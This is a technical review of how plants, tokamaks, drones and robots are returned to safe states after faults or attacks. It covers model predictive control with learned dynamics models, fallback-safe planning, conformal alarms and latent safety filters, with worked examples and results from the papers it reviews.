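*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes a simple simulation in which a controller adjusts its output to cancel a slowly varying disturbance and hold a quantity constant. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between the controller's output and the quantity it directly controls was 0.002. The correlation between the output and the disturbance, which have no direct link, was −0.999. More data would not help reveal the output's effect on the controlled quantity, because a good controller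 removes the correlation between them.

The algebra is short. Let a reading be y = G·u + v, where u is the command, G its true effect and v a disturbance. Fitting a line to logged values of u and y gives an estimate of

G + cov(v, u)/var(u).

The second term is zero if the command is uncorrelated with the disturbance. A perfect controller makes u = −v/G, so the second term becomes −G and the estimate becomes zero, much as in Kennaway's simulation. Other feedback loops can reverse the sign of the estimate. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, simulated a loop of two quantities in which the first raises the second with a strength of +1. A line fitted to the operating data had a slope of −0.125. A recourse calculation that relied on that estimate would push the plant the wrong way, and if the same model were used to compute the result, it would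 wrongly show that the push had worked.

RecAD's autoregression is partly protected against this because it fits each reading to the past values of all the others instead of comparing values at the same moment. If the log contains every relevant quantity and the samples are close enough together, it can recover the true effects in a loop like that of Desai and colleagues. But logs seldom contain every relevant quantity, and a disturbance such as the temperature of the cooling water may have no sensor.

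The standard remedy is to add a small random test signal, independent of the disturbance, to the command and measure how much of it appears in the reading. In the same simulated loop, this gave an estimate of 0.990, close to the true value of 1. On a running plant, the operators have to agree to the test, and the signal must be small enough to keep every quantity within its limits. The test therefore provides the least information about states near those limits, which recovery depends on.

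A simulator allows a stricter check. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) generates data from artificial plants with working control loops, and audits 119 of them by changing one variable at a time while keeping all the random inputs fixed. Real machines never repeat a run exactly, so *FactoryBench* (2026) approximates this by recording one run without a fault and several with it from the same starting conditions, then keeping the faulty run whose readings before the fault best match the fault-free one. Comparing the two runs measures the effect of the fault. Pairing a corrected run with an uncorrected one in the same way would measure the effect of a recommended action, a measurement missing from RecAD's results on the servers.

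## Planning a path to a safe state with a learned model of the dynamics

Returning a plant to a safe state takes commands that its equipment can carry out, given in the right order and early enough. Software can use a model of the plant's dynamics to search for such a sequence before anyone carries it out. Engineers have done this for decades with models written by hand. When the model is learned instead, the plan is based on predictions that include the model's errors.

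### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard method. The controller compares possible sequences of commands over the next few seconds or minutes and picks the best-scoring one that keeps the system within its limits. It carries out only the first command, then measures the system again and repeats the comparison.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, a survey of 30 papers, give a version designed for recovery. Write xₜ for the state at step t, uₜ for the command, C for the states that break no limit and S₀ for the recovery region. The controller chooses the commands that minimise a cost J, such as total valve movement, subject to four conditions:

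- x₀ is the plant's current state;
- xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ, where the tables of numbers A and B are the dynamics model;
- xₜ is in C at every step;
- x_T, the state at the end of the horizon, is in S₀.

Without the last condition, a plan could end like the car two feet from the wall, within its limits but certain to break them.

For example, in the two-variable plant from the previous section, x1 shrinks to 0.8 of its value at each step, and x2 becomes half its old value plus 0.4 of the old x1. A shock has just pushed x1 to 5. Suppose that x2 must never exceed 2.5, and that a valve can raise or lower x1 by at most 1 per step. The recovery region is every state with both readings within ±1. The plant stays there with the valve idle, because x2 can be at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 at the next step.

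| Step | No action: x1, x2 | Valve command | With the plan: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 0 | – | 5, 0 |
| 1 | 4, 2 | −1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 | 3.2, 2.6 | −1 | 1.4, 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.56, 2.58 | −0.7 | 0.42, 1.66 |
| 4 | 2.05, 2.31 | 0 | 0.34, 1.00 |

Without intervention, x2 exceeds its limit at step 2. The plan in the table reaches the recovery region by step 4 with the least total valve movement. Like RecAD's smallest correction, it ends exactly on the boundary, so a small disturbance can make it miss the region. If a new shock of 0.5 hits at step 1, x1 is 3.5 instead of 3, and even full valve force can no longer bring x2 below 1 by step 4. Solving again shows this while there is still time to act. The new plan keeps the valve at full force for two more steps and reaches the region at step 5.

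A learned model uses estimates of A and B, or replaces them with a neural network. Suppose the model's coefficient linking x1 to x2 is 0.4 but the true value is 0.5. The plan's predicted peak in x2 is then 2.2, but the actual peak is 2.75. Solving again after step 1 doesn't help, because the valve acts on x1 and takes another step to affect x2. No sequence of commands would have kept this plant within its limit, so the model wrongly classed the state as recoverable.

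### How prediction errors grow along the horizon

To predict ten steps ahead, software normally feeds the model's own output back into it nine times, so each step starts from an estimate that already contains the earlier errors. Suppose the model adds an error ε at every step and the plant multiplies any existing error by a factor a. After k steps the error is

ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ⁻¹).

| Steps ahead | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
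|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0ε | 1ε | 1.0ε |
| 5 | 3.4ε | 5ε | 6.1ε |
| 10 | 4.5ε | 10ε | 15.9ε |
| 20 | 4.9ε | 20ε | 57.3ε |

In a plant that settles by itself (a below 1), the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − a), which is 5ε when a is 0.8. In an unstable plant, it grows without limit. Measuring the plant at every step resets the error to zero, which is one reason MPC works well with mediocre models in ordinary operation. Recovery depends more on the far end of the horizon, where the predicted state must reach the recovery region. Designers can shorten the horizon, but this rules out slow recoveries. They can also tighten the limits by the largest error they expect, but this rules out some recoveries that would have worked.

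The formula also assumes that ε is constant. A learned model's error tends to be larger in states unlike its training data, and those are the states an anomaly produces. Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *TOKAMARK*, a benchmark for models of fusion plasma, warn that learned models may "fail silently" in such states. Optimisation adds to the problem, because if the model predicts too good an outcome for an unusual command, a search for the best plan will tend to select it.

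In *From Forecasting to Feedback*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that predicts well also produces good control. They used a physics-based simulation of a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field for fusion research. They recorded four sets of simulated runs, which were the same size but differed in variety, and trained a neural network on each set to predict how the plasma responds to the coil voltages. They then trained a controller inside each learned model by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to raise the controller's score. Finally, they ran each controller in the physics simulation under six conditions.

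| Varied in the training data | Prediction error | Runs completed | Average share of the run reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
| Physical parameters | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Target plasma current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The model with by far the lowest prediction error produced a controller that failed 43.2% of the way through the run in one condition. The controller from the model trained on varied physics got at least 94.2% of the way in every condition. This ranking could easily change, since each dataset had only one controller, run once per condition. The four networks were also not all built the same way. The effect of adding data is clearer. As the least varied dataset grew from 500 to 5,000 runs, the model's error fell from 0.345 to 0.135 on similar conditions but rose from 0.960 to 1.060 on different ones, so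 an engineer who tested it only on held-out runs from similar conditions would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, controllers did worse when trained with noise added to their actions, a common way to make controllers more robust. Those trained with the noise completed 5 of 24 runs, against 19 of 24 for those trained without it, although the researchers tried only one noise setting.

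### Keeping a fallback available when perception fails

All these plans start from a known state. A drone that uses a camera and a neural network to find its position can suddenly lose track of it when rain or darkness makes the images unlike the network's training data. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, describes a controller for this case. It uses learned perception with a dynamics model supplied by engineers.

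The method allows for the drone's full state estimate, which depends on the neural network, to become wrong by any amount. It assumes that a smaller set of fallback measurements, such as speed and tilt, stays accurate. A recovery region qualifies only if some control rule can keep the drone inside it using the fallback measurements alone, under any disturbance within a known bound. A region that required position data would be unusable when the state estimate failed, which is when the drone would need it.

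The recovery region therefore depends on the drone's surroundings. In one simulation, a drone loses its vision while landing with open sky above, and the recovery region consists of states high enough for it to keep climbing safely. In another, the drone must stay inside a box, but it cannot avoid the walls without a position estimate, so it has to land.

At every time step, the controller computes two plans together. The nominal plan pursues the mission and uses the full state estimate. The fallback plan uses only the fallback measurements, and it must satisfy the following conditions for every disturbance within the bound and every perception error of the size that the designers tolerate in normal operation:

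- the plant stays within its limits for the next T steps;
- the plant is in the recovery region at step T + 1;
- the first command is the same as the nominal plan's first command.

The guarantee depends on both plans starting with the same command. Suppose the controller computes both plans at step 10 and carries out that command, and the alarm goes off at step 11. The drone has already completed the first step of the fallback plan, so it can continue with the second without the controller computing a new plan from a position estimate that is no longer reliable.

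These conditions restrict normal flight because the controller cannot choose a command that would leave the drone without a fallback. Sinha and colleagues show this with a drone that has to cross a road where it must not land. The drone approaches with a fallback that lands on the near side, slows down, and crosses once it has found a fallback that reaches the far side. They also tested a controller that flies normally and looks for a fallback only after vision fails. With that controller, the drone was over the road when its vision failed, and it crash-landed there.

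Sinha and colleagues prove that the system will stay within its limits if a safe pair of plans exists at the start and the alarm goes off no later than the first perception error too large to tolerate. The designer chooses how large an error to tolerate. A higher tolerance triggers the fallback less often but makes the drone fly more cautiously all the time.

The proof therefore depends on the alarm. Sinha and colleagues set its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a rough anomaly score into an alarm with a known miss rate. They record trial runs with the true state available, and note the anomaly score at the first moment in each run when the perception error exceeds the bound. In operation, the alarm goes off unless the current score is lower than nearly all the recorded ones. If the designers accept a risk δ and the trials produced n perception failures,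 the chance that the alarm misses a failure is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1),

as long as the trials and the real operation come from the same mix of conditions. A total risk of 5% requires at least 20 recorded failures, since with fewer the alarm would have to be on permanently. If conditions change, the bound gains a further term that nobody can usefully limit without more assumptions. The guarantee covers rain if the trials included rain, but not a kind of weather that no one thought to test.

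The complete system was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and the test runs added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which needs only a speed reading. In 900 test runs, after 100 for calibration, the measured miss rate stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting. With an accepted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs in which it braked, it would otherwise have left the runway.

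All of these results come from simulation, and the drone tests used an alarm that was never wrong. The controller has no way to return to normal operation after a fault, so an aircraft that stops for a passing shower stays stopped until someone intervenes. A later planner, AESOP, keeps several fallbacks available at once while a language model chooses between them.

### Ramp-downs designed in advance for a real tokamak

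The best hardware evidence for planning with a learned dynamics model comes from fusion research. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. Each run of a tokamak, called a pulse or shot, ends with a ramp-down that reduces the plasma's current and energy. If the plasma becomes unstable first, it can disrupt, or collapse suddenly, which at high current can damage the machine. Ramping down reduces this danger but pushes the plasma towards several stability limits at once. At JET, a larger tokamak in Britain, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of disrupted pulses from about 20% to about 50%.

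Physics simulators handle this phase badly, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural state-space model. It consists of equations for how the plasma's state changes under given commands, with neural networks standing in for the terms that physicists cannot write down. The equation for the stored energy W, for example, is

dW/dt = −W/τ + I²·N₁ − nV·N₂ + P,

where I is the plasma current, n its density, V its volume and P the external heating power. N₁ and N₂ are neural networks that estimate electrical heating and radiation. The confinement time τ, a measure of how long the plasma holds its energy, comes from a standard formula with fitted constants. Another network can adjust that formula by at most 25% in either direction. Because the physics is built in, the networks have less to learn. Earlier models without this structure often needed thousands of pulses.

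Wang and colleagues trained their model on 311 pulses and checked it on another 131. Only five pulses in the data came near the high-performance conditions of the experiment, and none of those had a complete ramp-down. On the 131 pulses used for checking, the model typically predicted the main quantities over whole ramp-downs to within tens of percent, though the worst 5% of cases could be far off. This is crude by the standards of engineering simulation, but the model is fast enough for one graphics processor to simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs per second.

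That speed let them account for uncertainty in the design. They used reinforcement learning to find a schedule for the current, the plasma's shape and the heating power, and scored each candidate on many simulated plasmas with different starting states, heat losses and control errors. The score penalised a schedule for the time it took and for the current and energy that remained, with a large added penalty if more than 5% of the simulated plasmas crossed a stability limit. The finished schedule depends only on time and does not react to the plasma. Engineers programmed it into the machine by hand before the pulse.

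The ramp-downs in use before the experiment had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes and 4 kilojoules. The target was to get below 40,000 amperes and 0.5 kilojoules without a disruption. An early optimised schedule reached those levels before the plasma disrupted, but it exposed an old software fault in the control of the plasma's position, which took two pulses to fix. The next pulse disrupted because the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, which made the vertical instability grow about ten times faster. Wang and colleagues added errors in the gap to the simulated uncertainties and computed a new schedule. A later pulse had similar gap errors with almost no effect on stability, and the last five pulses of the experiment all ended at low current and energy.

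For a stricter test, the researchers raised the starting current from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes, a level for which TCV had no ramp-down data in these conditions, and published the model's predictions alongside the results of two pulses. Both pulses ended successfully. In one, the stored energy and density stayed close to the prediction, and errors in controlling the plasma's shape caused most of the differences. The other departed further because a heating beam lost power and an unexpected instability was present from the start. The schedule had enough margin to handle both problems, although the model included neither.

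Energy at termination showed a statistically significant improvement over the five earlier high-performance pulses (p = 0.0025). The improvement in current was significant only when the two debugging pulses were excluded (p = 0.024, compared with 0.12 when they were included). Wang and colleagues urge caution because the experiment had only nine pulses and a tokamak's condition drifts from day to day. They also note that the schedules were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the dynamics model rather than from reinforcement learning.

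They demonstrated a safe termination planned before each pulse, rather than a reaction to a fault. They leave robustness to failing hardware for future work, and suggest either adjusting the schedule in real time or choosing from a library of schedules prepared in advance. Each schedule in the library could serve as a fallback, but the machine would still need to detect the fault and select the right schedule within milliseconds.

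### Learned plasma models in real time

Two studies from 2026 come closer to real-time use. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained dynamics models on about 16,000 pulses from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They found that MPC worked well only with settings that took too long to compute during a pulse, so they moved the search offline and trained a controller inside an ensemble of 25 learned models. In operation, the controller needs only a quick calculation at each step.

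The dynamics models had learned from cleaned-up measurements that analysts reconstruct after a pulse, but a live controller receives noisier estimates. Sonker and colleagues trained another network to imitate the noisier signals and used its output while training the controller. In simulated tests of controlling the plasma's rotation with readings like those available live, this cut the total penalty from 1,032 to 405. A recovery planner has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because a fault often degrades the sensors too.

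The controller then ran on the real machine for two pulses. In the first, it tracked a rotation target with a typical error of about 20% of the target. In the second, the electron temperature was already rising sharply when the controller took over, and it averaged 0.56 keV above a target that averaged 1.4 keV. These pulses show that a controller trained in a learned model can run live, but its task was to follow a target, not to recover from a fault. Sonker and colleagues note that sensors and actuators often drop out in real experiments and that the controller's training does not yet include such failures.

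*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that takes the desired plasma shape and directly outputs the coil currents that should produce it. This avoids long predictions, in which errors would accumulate. A conventional controller produces the requested currents, so the network doesn't act directly on the hardware or its protective limits. Because the target shape is an input, it can change mid-pulse, for instance when an alarm calls for an early ramp-down. The paper demonstrates early termination after such an alarm in simulation, and partly in experiments on TCV. The method assumes that stray currents in the vessel wall are negligible or can be cancelled, which holds better in steady operation than during a fast shutdown.

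### Recovering from corrupted sensors before a deadline

A dynamics model can also replace sensors. Most research on this concerns attacks, such as fake GPS signals or sound waves that disturb a drone's gyroscope, but the method works in the same way for a sensor that fails by accident. Lu and colleagues describe a common procedure:

1. After a detector raises the alarm, the software stops using the suspect readings.
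2. It takes the last state recorded before the attack began and runs the model forward from there, using the commands that the plant has since received. This gives an estimate of the current state.
3. It calculates a deadline, the time by which the plant must have reached safety.
4. A recovery controller solves the MPC problem given earlier, with the estimate as its starting point and a horizon T that ends before the deadline.

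The deadline exists because the estimate gets worse the longer the model runs without fresh measurements. Engineers can calculate the deadline with reachability analysis, which works out every state the plant could be in at each future moment. Suppose a drone knows its position to within 0.5 m when it loses GPS, and unmeasured wind can shift it by up to 0.3 m/s. After t seconds, its position is uncertain by 0.5 + 0.3t metres. If it is trying to hold the middle of a corridor with walls 5 m away on each side, it could hit a wall after 15 s. If it has to land on a pad that extends 2 m from its centre, it must land within 5 s to be sure of hitting the pad. If the attack began 3 s before the detector flagged it, the last trustworthy state is 3 s old, and the drone has 2 s left to land.

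One paper that Lu and colleagues review makes a similar calculation for when an attacker is pushing the plant towards an unsafe state. Inertia keeps the plant within its stable region for some time however hard the attacker pushes, and the defenders use this guaranteed time to restart the compromised software piece by piece.

Some systems keep the normal controller and feed it the model's state estimates. This avoids an abrupt change of control, but the controller continues the mission while the estimates become less accurate. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) reports that two such methods for robotic vehicles can handle an attack on one sensor, where the error stays small, but are ineffective when several sensors are attacked together. The paper proposes diagnosing which sensors are affected so that the vehicle can keep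 using the rest.

Lu and colleagues also test a learned model on a simulated power grid with 30 connection points, a standard test case based on part of an American network. An attack threatened to push transmission line 22 above its current limit of 0.16 per unit (0.16 times a chosen reference current). MPC with a correct hand-written model kept the current within the limit, but it failed when the model wrongly listed line 27 as the one under attack. The learned version estimated A and B by least squares from data recorded before the attack, and could update them during operation from readings still considered reliable. It kept line 22 within its limit despite starting with the same mistake, and succeeded again on a grid with 118 connection points. The method assumes that the grid responds linearly, so a fault that changes the response altogether could still make it fail.

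If the attacker can strike again, the recovery plan must end in a state where a new attack can't succeed. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani et al., 2025) studies attackers who can switch on equipment that the controller has switched off. In its method, the recovery must end in a region where none of the vulnerable equipment can operate, and must avoid any state where it can operate on the way there. The paper's models are written by hand, but the same requirement applies to a learned planner. Without it, the planner's recovery region would include states that are safe only while nobody interferes.

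Most of these methods also rely on engineers to specify the target beforehand. Cardenas (2024), in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, argues that recovery has to be automatic because human analysts can take hours or days to understand an attack, and a reactor may explode before they do. He points out that automatic recovery still fails if nobody has loaded a target set or if the chosen place is no longer safe. For example, a flat roof on a drone's map may have people on it by the time the drone needs to land, and neither the map nor a model of the drone's flight would show them.

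## Training recovery policies and safety filters

Model predictive control may be too slow during an anomaly, so engineers can do most of the computing beforehand. Software evaluates many states, usually in simulation, and stores how safe each one is and which action is best there, either in a table or in a neural network that approximates the table.

### The safety value function

The calculation starts from a margin, a number that measures how far a state is from failure and drops to zero or below when the plant fails. For a car, the margin could be the distance to the nearest wall. It describes only the present, so the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour still has a positive margin. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the plant will ever have, starting from state s, if it takes the best possible actions. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, give the rule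 that defines it:

V(s) = min{margin(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

The value of a state cannot exceed either its present margin or the value of the best state within reach. If V(s) is positive, some course of action avoids failure permanently, so the safe set consists of all states with positive values. Engineers call this calculation Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. It identifies more states as safe than Kim and colleagues' test for recoverable states, which considers only one fallback.

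A robot moves on a grid of twelve cells with a pit at B4. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, and its margin is the number of moves between it and the pit. Cell B3 is so slippery that a robot there slides into the pit whatever it does. The table gives the value of each cell.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0 (trap, margin 1) | 0 (pit) |
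| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Cells A4, B3 and C4 are all one move from the pit, so each has a margin of 1. At A4 the robot can stay put, so the value is 1. At B3 every action leads to the pit, so the value is min{1, 0} = 0. A computer finds these values by setting each one equal to the cell's margin and then applying the rule to all the cells until no value changes. One pass is enough here. If B2 were also so slippery that the robot could only slide to B3, a second pass would lower B2's value to 0 as well.

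A safety filter lets a proposed action through if the value of the next state is above a threshold δ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the robot is at B2, δ is 0, and the task controller proposes moving right to B3, which has a value of 0. The filter sends the robot to A2, B1 or C2 instead, which each have a value of 3. If it picks B1, the task controller may propose B2 again and then B3 again. The robot could go back and forth forever, staying safe but never reaching its goal.

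Learned versions usually give the future slightly less weight, using a discount γ just below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·margin(s) + γ·min{margin(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

The discount makes repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it also makes states from which failure is unavoidable look safer than they are. With γ = 0.9, the trap's value rises from 0 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so a threshold of 0 would let the robot enter it. A higher threshold guards against this and against errors in the learned value. Cao and Bansal use 0.15 in simulation and 0.2 on a real robot.

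Exact tables work only for systems with a few state variables. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) checked a learned filter for a simulated car against exact values at 125,000 states, using 50 values for each of two coordinates and a heading. Six variables at the same resolution would need more than 15 billion states, and a table over camera images would need a variable for each of thousands of pixels.

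### Learning the values from camera images

It is also hard to write a formula for how close a robot is to some failures, such as knocking over a vase or spilling a bag, although a camera image may make it obvious. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters for such cases. These filters learn the value function inside a world model, which is a dynamics model for camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and another network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

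To build the filter, engineers train a classifier on images labelled as safe or failed, and use its output as the margin. They then use reinforcement learning inside the world model to train two networks, one that estimates V and a recovery policy that chooses the action with the highest value. In operation, the world model predicts the state that a proposed action would lead to, and the filter compares that state's value with the threshold.

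The robot can practise avoiding failures without breaking anything, but the world model and classifier must still be trained on examples of failure. For one simulated task, moving a globe to a shelf without toppling a vase, Cao and Bansal used 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 failed. If the world model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, the value function will contain the same error, and the filter will intervene late or not at all.

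### When the world model is wrong

UNISafe (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) treats a latent state as unfamiliar, and therefore as a failure, when the predictions of several networks disagree by more than a set amount. The value function then steers the robot away from such states. Another method, ACoFi, leaves the value function unchanged and adjusts the filter's threshold. The threshold becomes stricter when the estimated value of an action turns out to be higher than a second estimate based on the next state.

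Cao and Bansal devised a test in which both UNISafe and ACoFi miss the world model's error. They trained the model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car hit an obstacle with either filter. UNISafe's networks still made similar predictions, although all of them were wrong. ACoFi's warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both estimates used in the score came from the same faulty model.

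Their own filter measures the model's error directly, by comparing the latent state the model predicted at each step with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest value it can find inside. When the model predicts well, the ball is small and the filter behaves much like the original. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

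The radius is a quantile of past errors, and a feedback rule called adaptive conformal inference adjusts the level that determines which quantile is used. The designers choose α, the share of steps at which the error may exceed the radius. They set α to 0.2 and the rule's step size to 0.05, so each such miss lowers the level by 0.04, which increases the radius, and each step without a miss raises the level by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. A cap on the radius, calculated from earlier runs, keeps the search away from latent states that make no physical sense.

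Cao and Bansal prove a limit on the share of misses, but it is weak for short runs. With the settings they used on a real robot, the share over T steps is at most

0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T

with a probability of at least 75%. For ten seconds at 15 steps a second, that allows misses at 56% of the steps. The limit applies to prediction errors, not failures, and it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts intervening. They acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

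Researchers tested four safety filters on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying recorded runs 480 times in all. In ordinary conditions, every filter rescued many of the failing runs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the original latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the error-based filter prevented many. When images reached the world model ten steps late (two-thirds of a second), the error-based filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the other three. The extra search raised computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, still within the 67 available.

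In the simulated vase task, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate when the researchers disrupted the model's timing or delayed its images, but it classed so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The error-based filter also left more tasks unfinished under these conditions. The filter could pull the arm back from the vase, but the task controller had never been trained to resume from there.

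### Training against plausible disturbances

An error-based filter can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. Seo and Bajcsy prepare for bad outcomes during training. Their example is a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera cannot measure. Their method, LUCID, adds an opponent to the value function:

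V(s) = min{margin(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state)}.

On the grid, suppose that after any move a gust may push the robot one cell down the table, from row A to B or from B to C. The value of cell A4 then falls from 1 to 0, because the gust can push the robot into the pit if it stays there and into the trap if it moves left to A3. Cell A3 keeps its value of 2, but only because the robot can move left, since staying there is no longer safe.

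Deciding which disturbances to allow is much harder in a latent space, because a small change to the numbers may correspond to nothing physical. LUCID trains a network to find the worst disturbance within two limits. The disturbed prediction must stay statistically close to the original one, and the resulting latent state must resemble the training data. Both limits are set by conformal prediction on separate runs. For the simulated car with disturbances to its position, the filter classed 2.3% of safe states as unsafe, compared with 75.9% without the second limit. Halving the first limit raised the share of unsafe states that the filter missed from 6.6% to 27.1%.

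Seo and Bajcsy also simulated a robot arm that tilts one block to slide a second onto a third, varying friction and mass between runs. In one test, a trained policy controlled the arm and could respond to what the filter did. In another, the arm replayed previously successful human commands under 20 different physical settings.

| Filter | Policy: completed | Policy: failed | Policy: unfinished | Replay: completed | Replay: failed | Replay: unfinished |
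|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 2% | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Original latent filter | 45% | 54% | 1% | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 8% | 34% | 11% | 55% |
| LUCID without the second limit | 0% | 43% | 57% | 5% | 6% | 89% |

With the policy in control, LUCID prevented failures, and most of those runs finished the task. The replayed commands could not adapt to an intervention, so when LUCID prevented a failure, the task was left unfinished. The last row shows the risk of simply making a filter more cautious. With the policy in control, that filter kept every run from finishing the task, and the arm still failed in 43% of runs.

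LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% on a real robot serving the egg, with different tapes on the spatula to vary the friction. Its disturbances come from what the world model has learned, so they cannot cover outcomes missing from the training data. LUCID would probably fail on the car that suddenly goes 1.5 times as fast, whereas the error-based filter would at least detect the change. A designer could try to combine the two methods, but neither paper compares its filter with the other's.

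### Safe actions refused because of the encoder

Filters can also fail because the encoder discards information they need. An encoder trained to predict its own next output may leave out a small obstacle if including it doesn't improve those predictions. The filter then receives the same input for two scenes that differ only in the obstacle, so it must accept an action in both or refuse it in both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much needless caution this causes.

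One way to compare encoders is to group logged actions into cells with similar latent states and similar commands, then measure the overlap, which is the share of all safe actions that lie in cells containing a hazardous one. A filter that makes a single decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions if it is to accept no logged hazard. For example, if a cell holds nine safe actions and one hazardous one, the filter must refuse all ten to stop the hazardous one. Real filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap does not predict how many safe actions they will refuse.

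Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels in a simulation of a ball in a U-shaped maze. A block appeared in a random place in the maze and was visible only to the camera. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| Where the safety labels are used | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
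| Classifier on top of the finished world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder for safety alone | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The first filter met its overall target, accepting 1.8% of hazards, but it accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. The overall rate was low because the filter did better on hazards caused by the walls, which can be predicted from the ball's position and speed. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, it never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one. An assessor who saw only the overall rate would have no sign that the filter did not account for the block's position.

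Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of runs and the block in 11%. The filter with a separate encoder cut these collision rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, partly because they often stopped the ball short of its goal. These results come from one maze and one world model, and a separate encoder may help less where the world model already keeps the information the filter needs.

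### Steering back to familiar states

A recovery policy needs a target, but an unforeseen anomaly may have no prepared recovery region. One option is to aim for states like those in the training data, where the ordinary controller works. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues tried an early form of this in a driving simulator in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021). They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on images of streets without obstacles. It rebuilds familiar views well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the image and its copy serves as an anomaly score.

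The software extrapolates the score seven steps ahead and takes over if it predicts that the score will stay above a limit. Over the next 30 steps (less than two seconds), it tries combinations of steering, throttle and brake and learns which ones slow the rise of the score. It minimises the rate of increase because the score may rise whatever the software does, just as a car braking in front of an obstacle still gets closer to it, but more slowly.

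In nine scenarios with unfamiliar stationary obstacles, the car avoided 71% of collisions at 20 km/h, compared with 24% when it chose actions at random and none when it did not respond. Random driving is a weak baseline, however. The alarm went off about 8 m from the obstacle on average, and a car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 km/h stops in about 3 m, so a fixed rule to brake hard at the alarm might have done better than the search. Maguire and colleagues did not test such a rule. They aimed to show that reducing unfamiliarity can produce sensible actions without any knowledge of obstacles.

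The car can also have a familiar view from an unsafe position. In some runs, the score fell because the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the image. On a busy road, the forward-facing camera would not show a vehicle coming up from behind in that lane.

UNISafe builds a similar preference for familiar states into the value function, so the robot can avoid unfamiliar ones several steps ahead instead of trying actions after the alarm. The stalled arm shows that this preference can hinder recovery from a real disturbance, when the way back may lead through states the model has never seen. The error-based filter lets the robot cross such states as long as the predictions there prove accurate.

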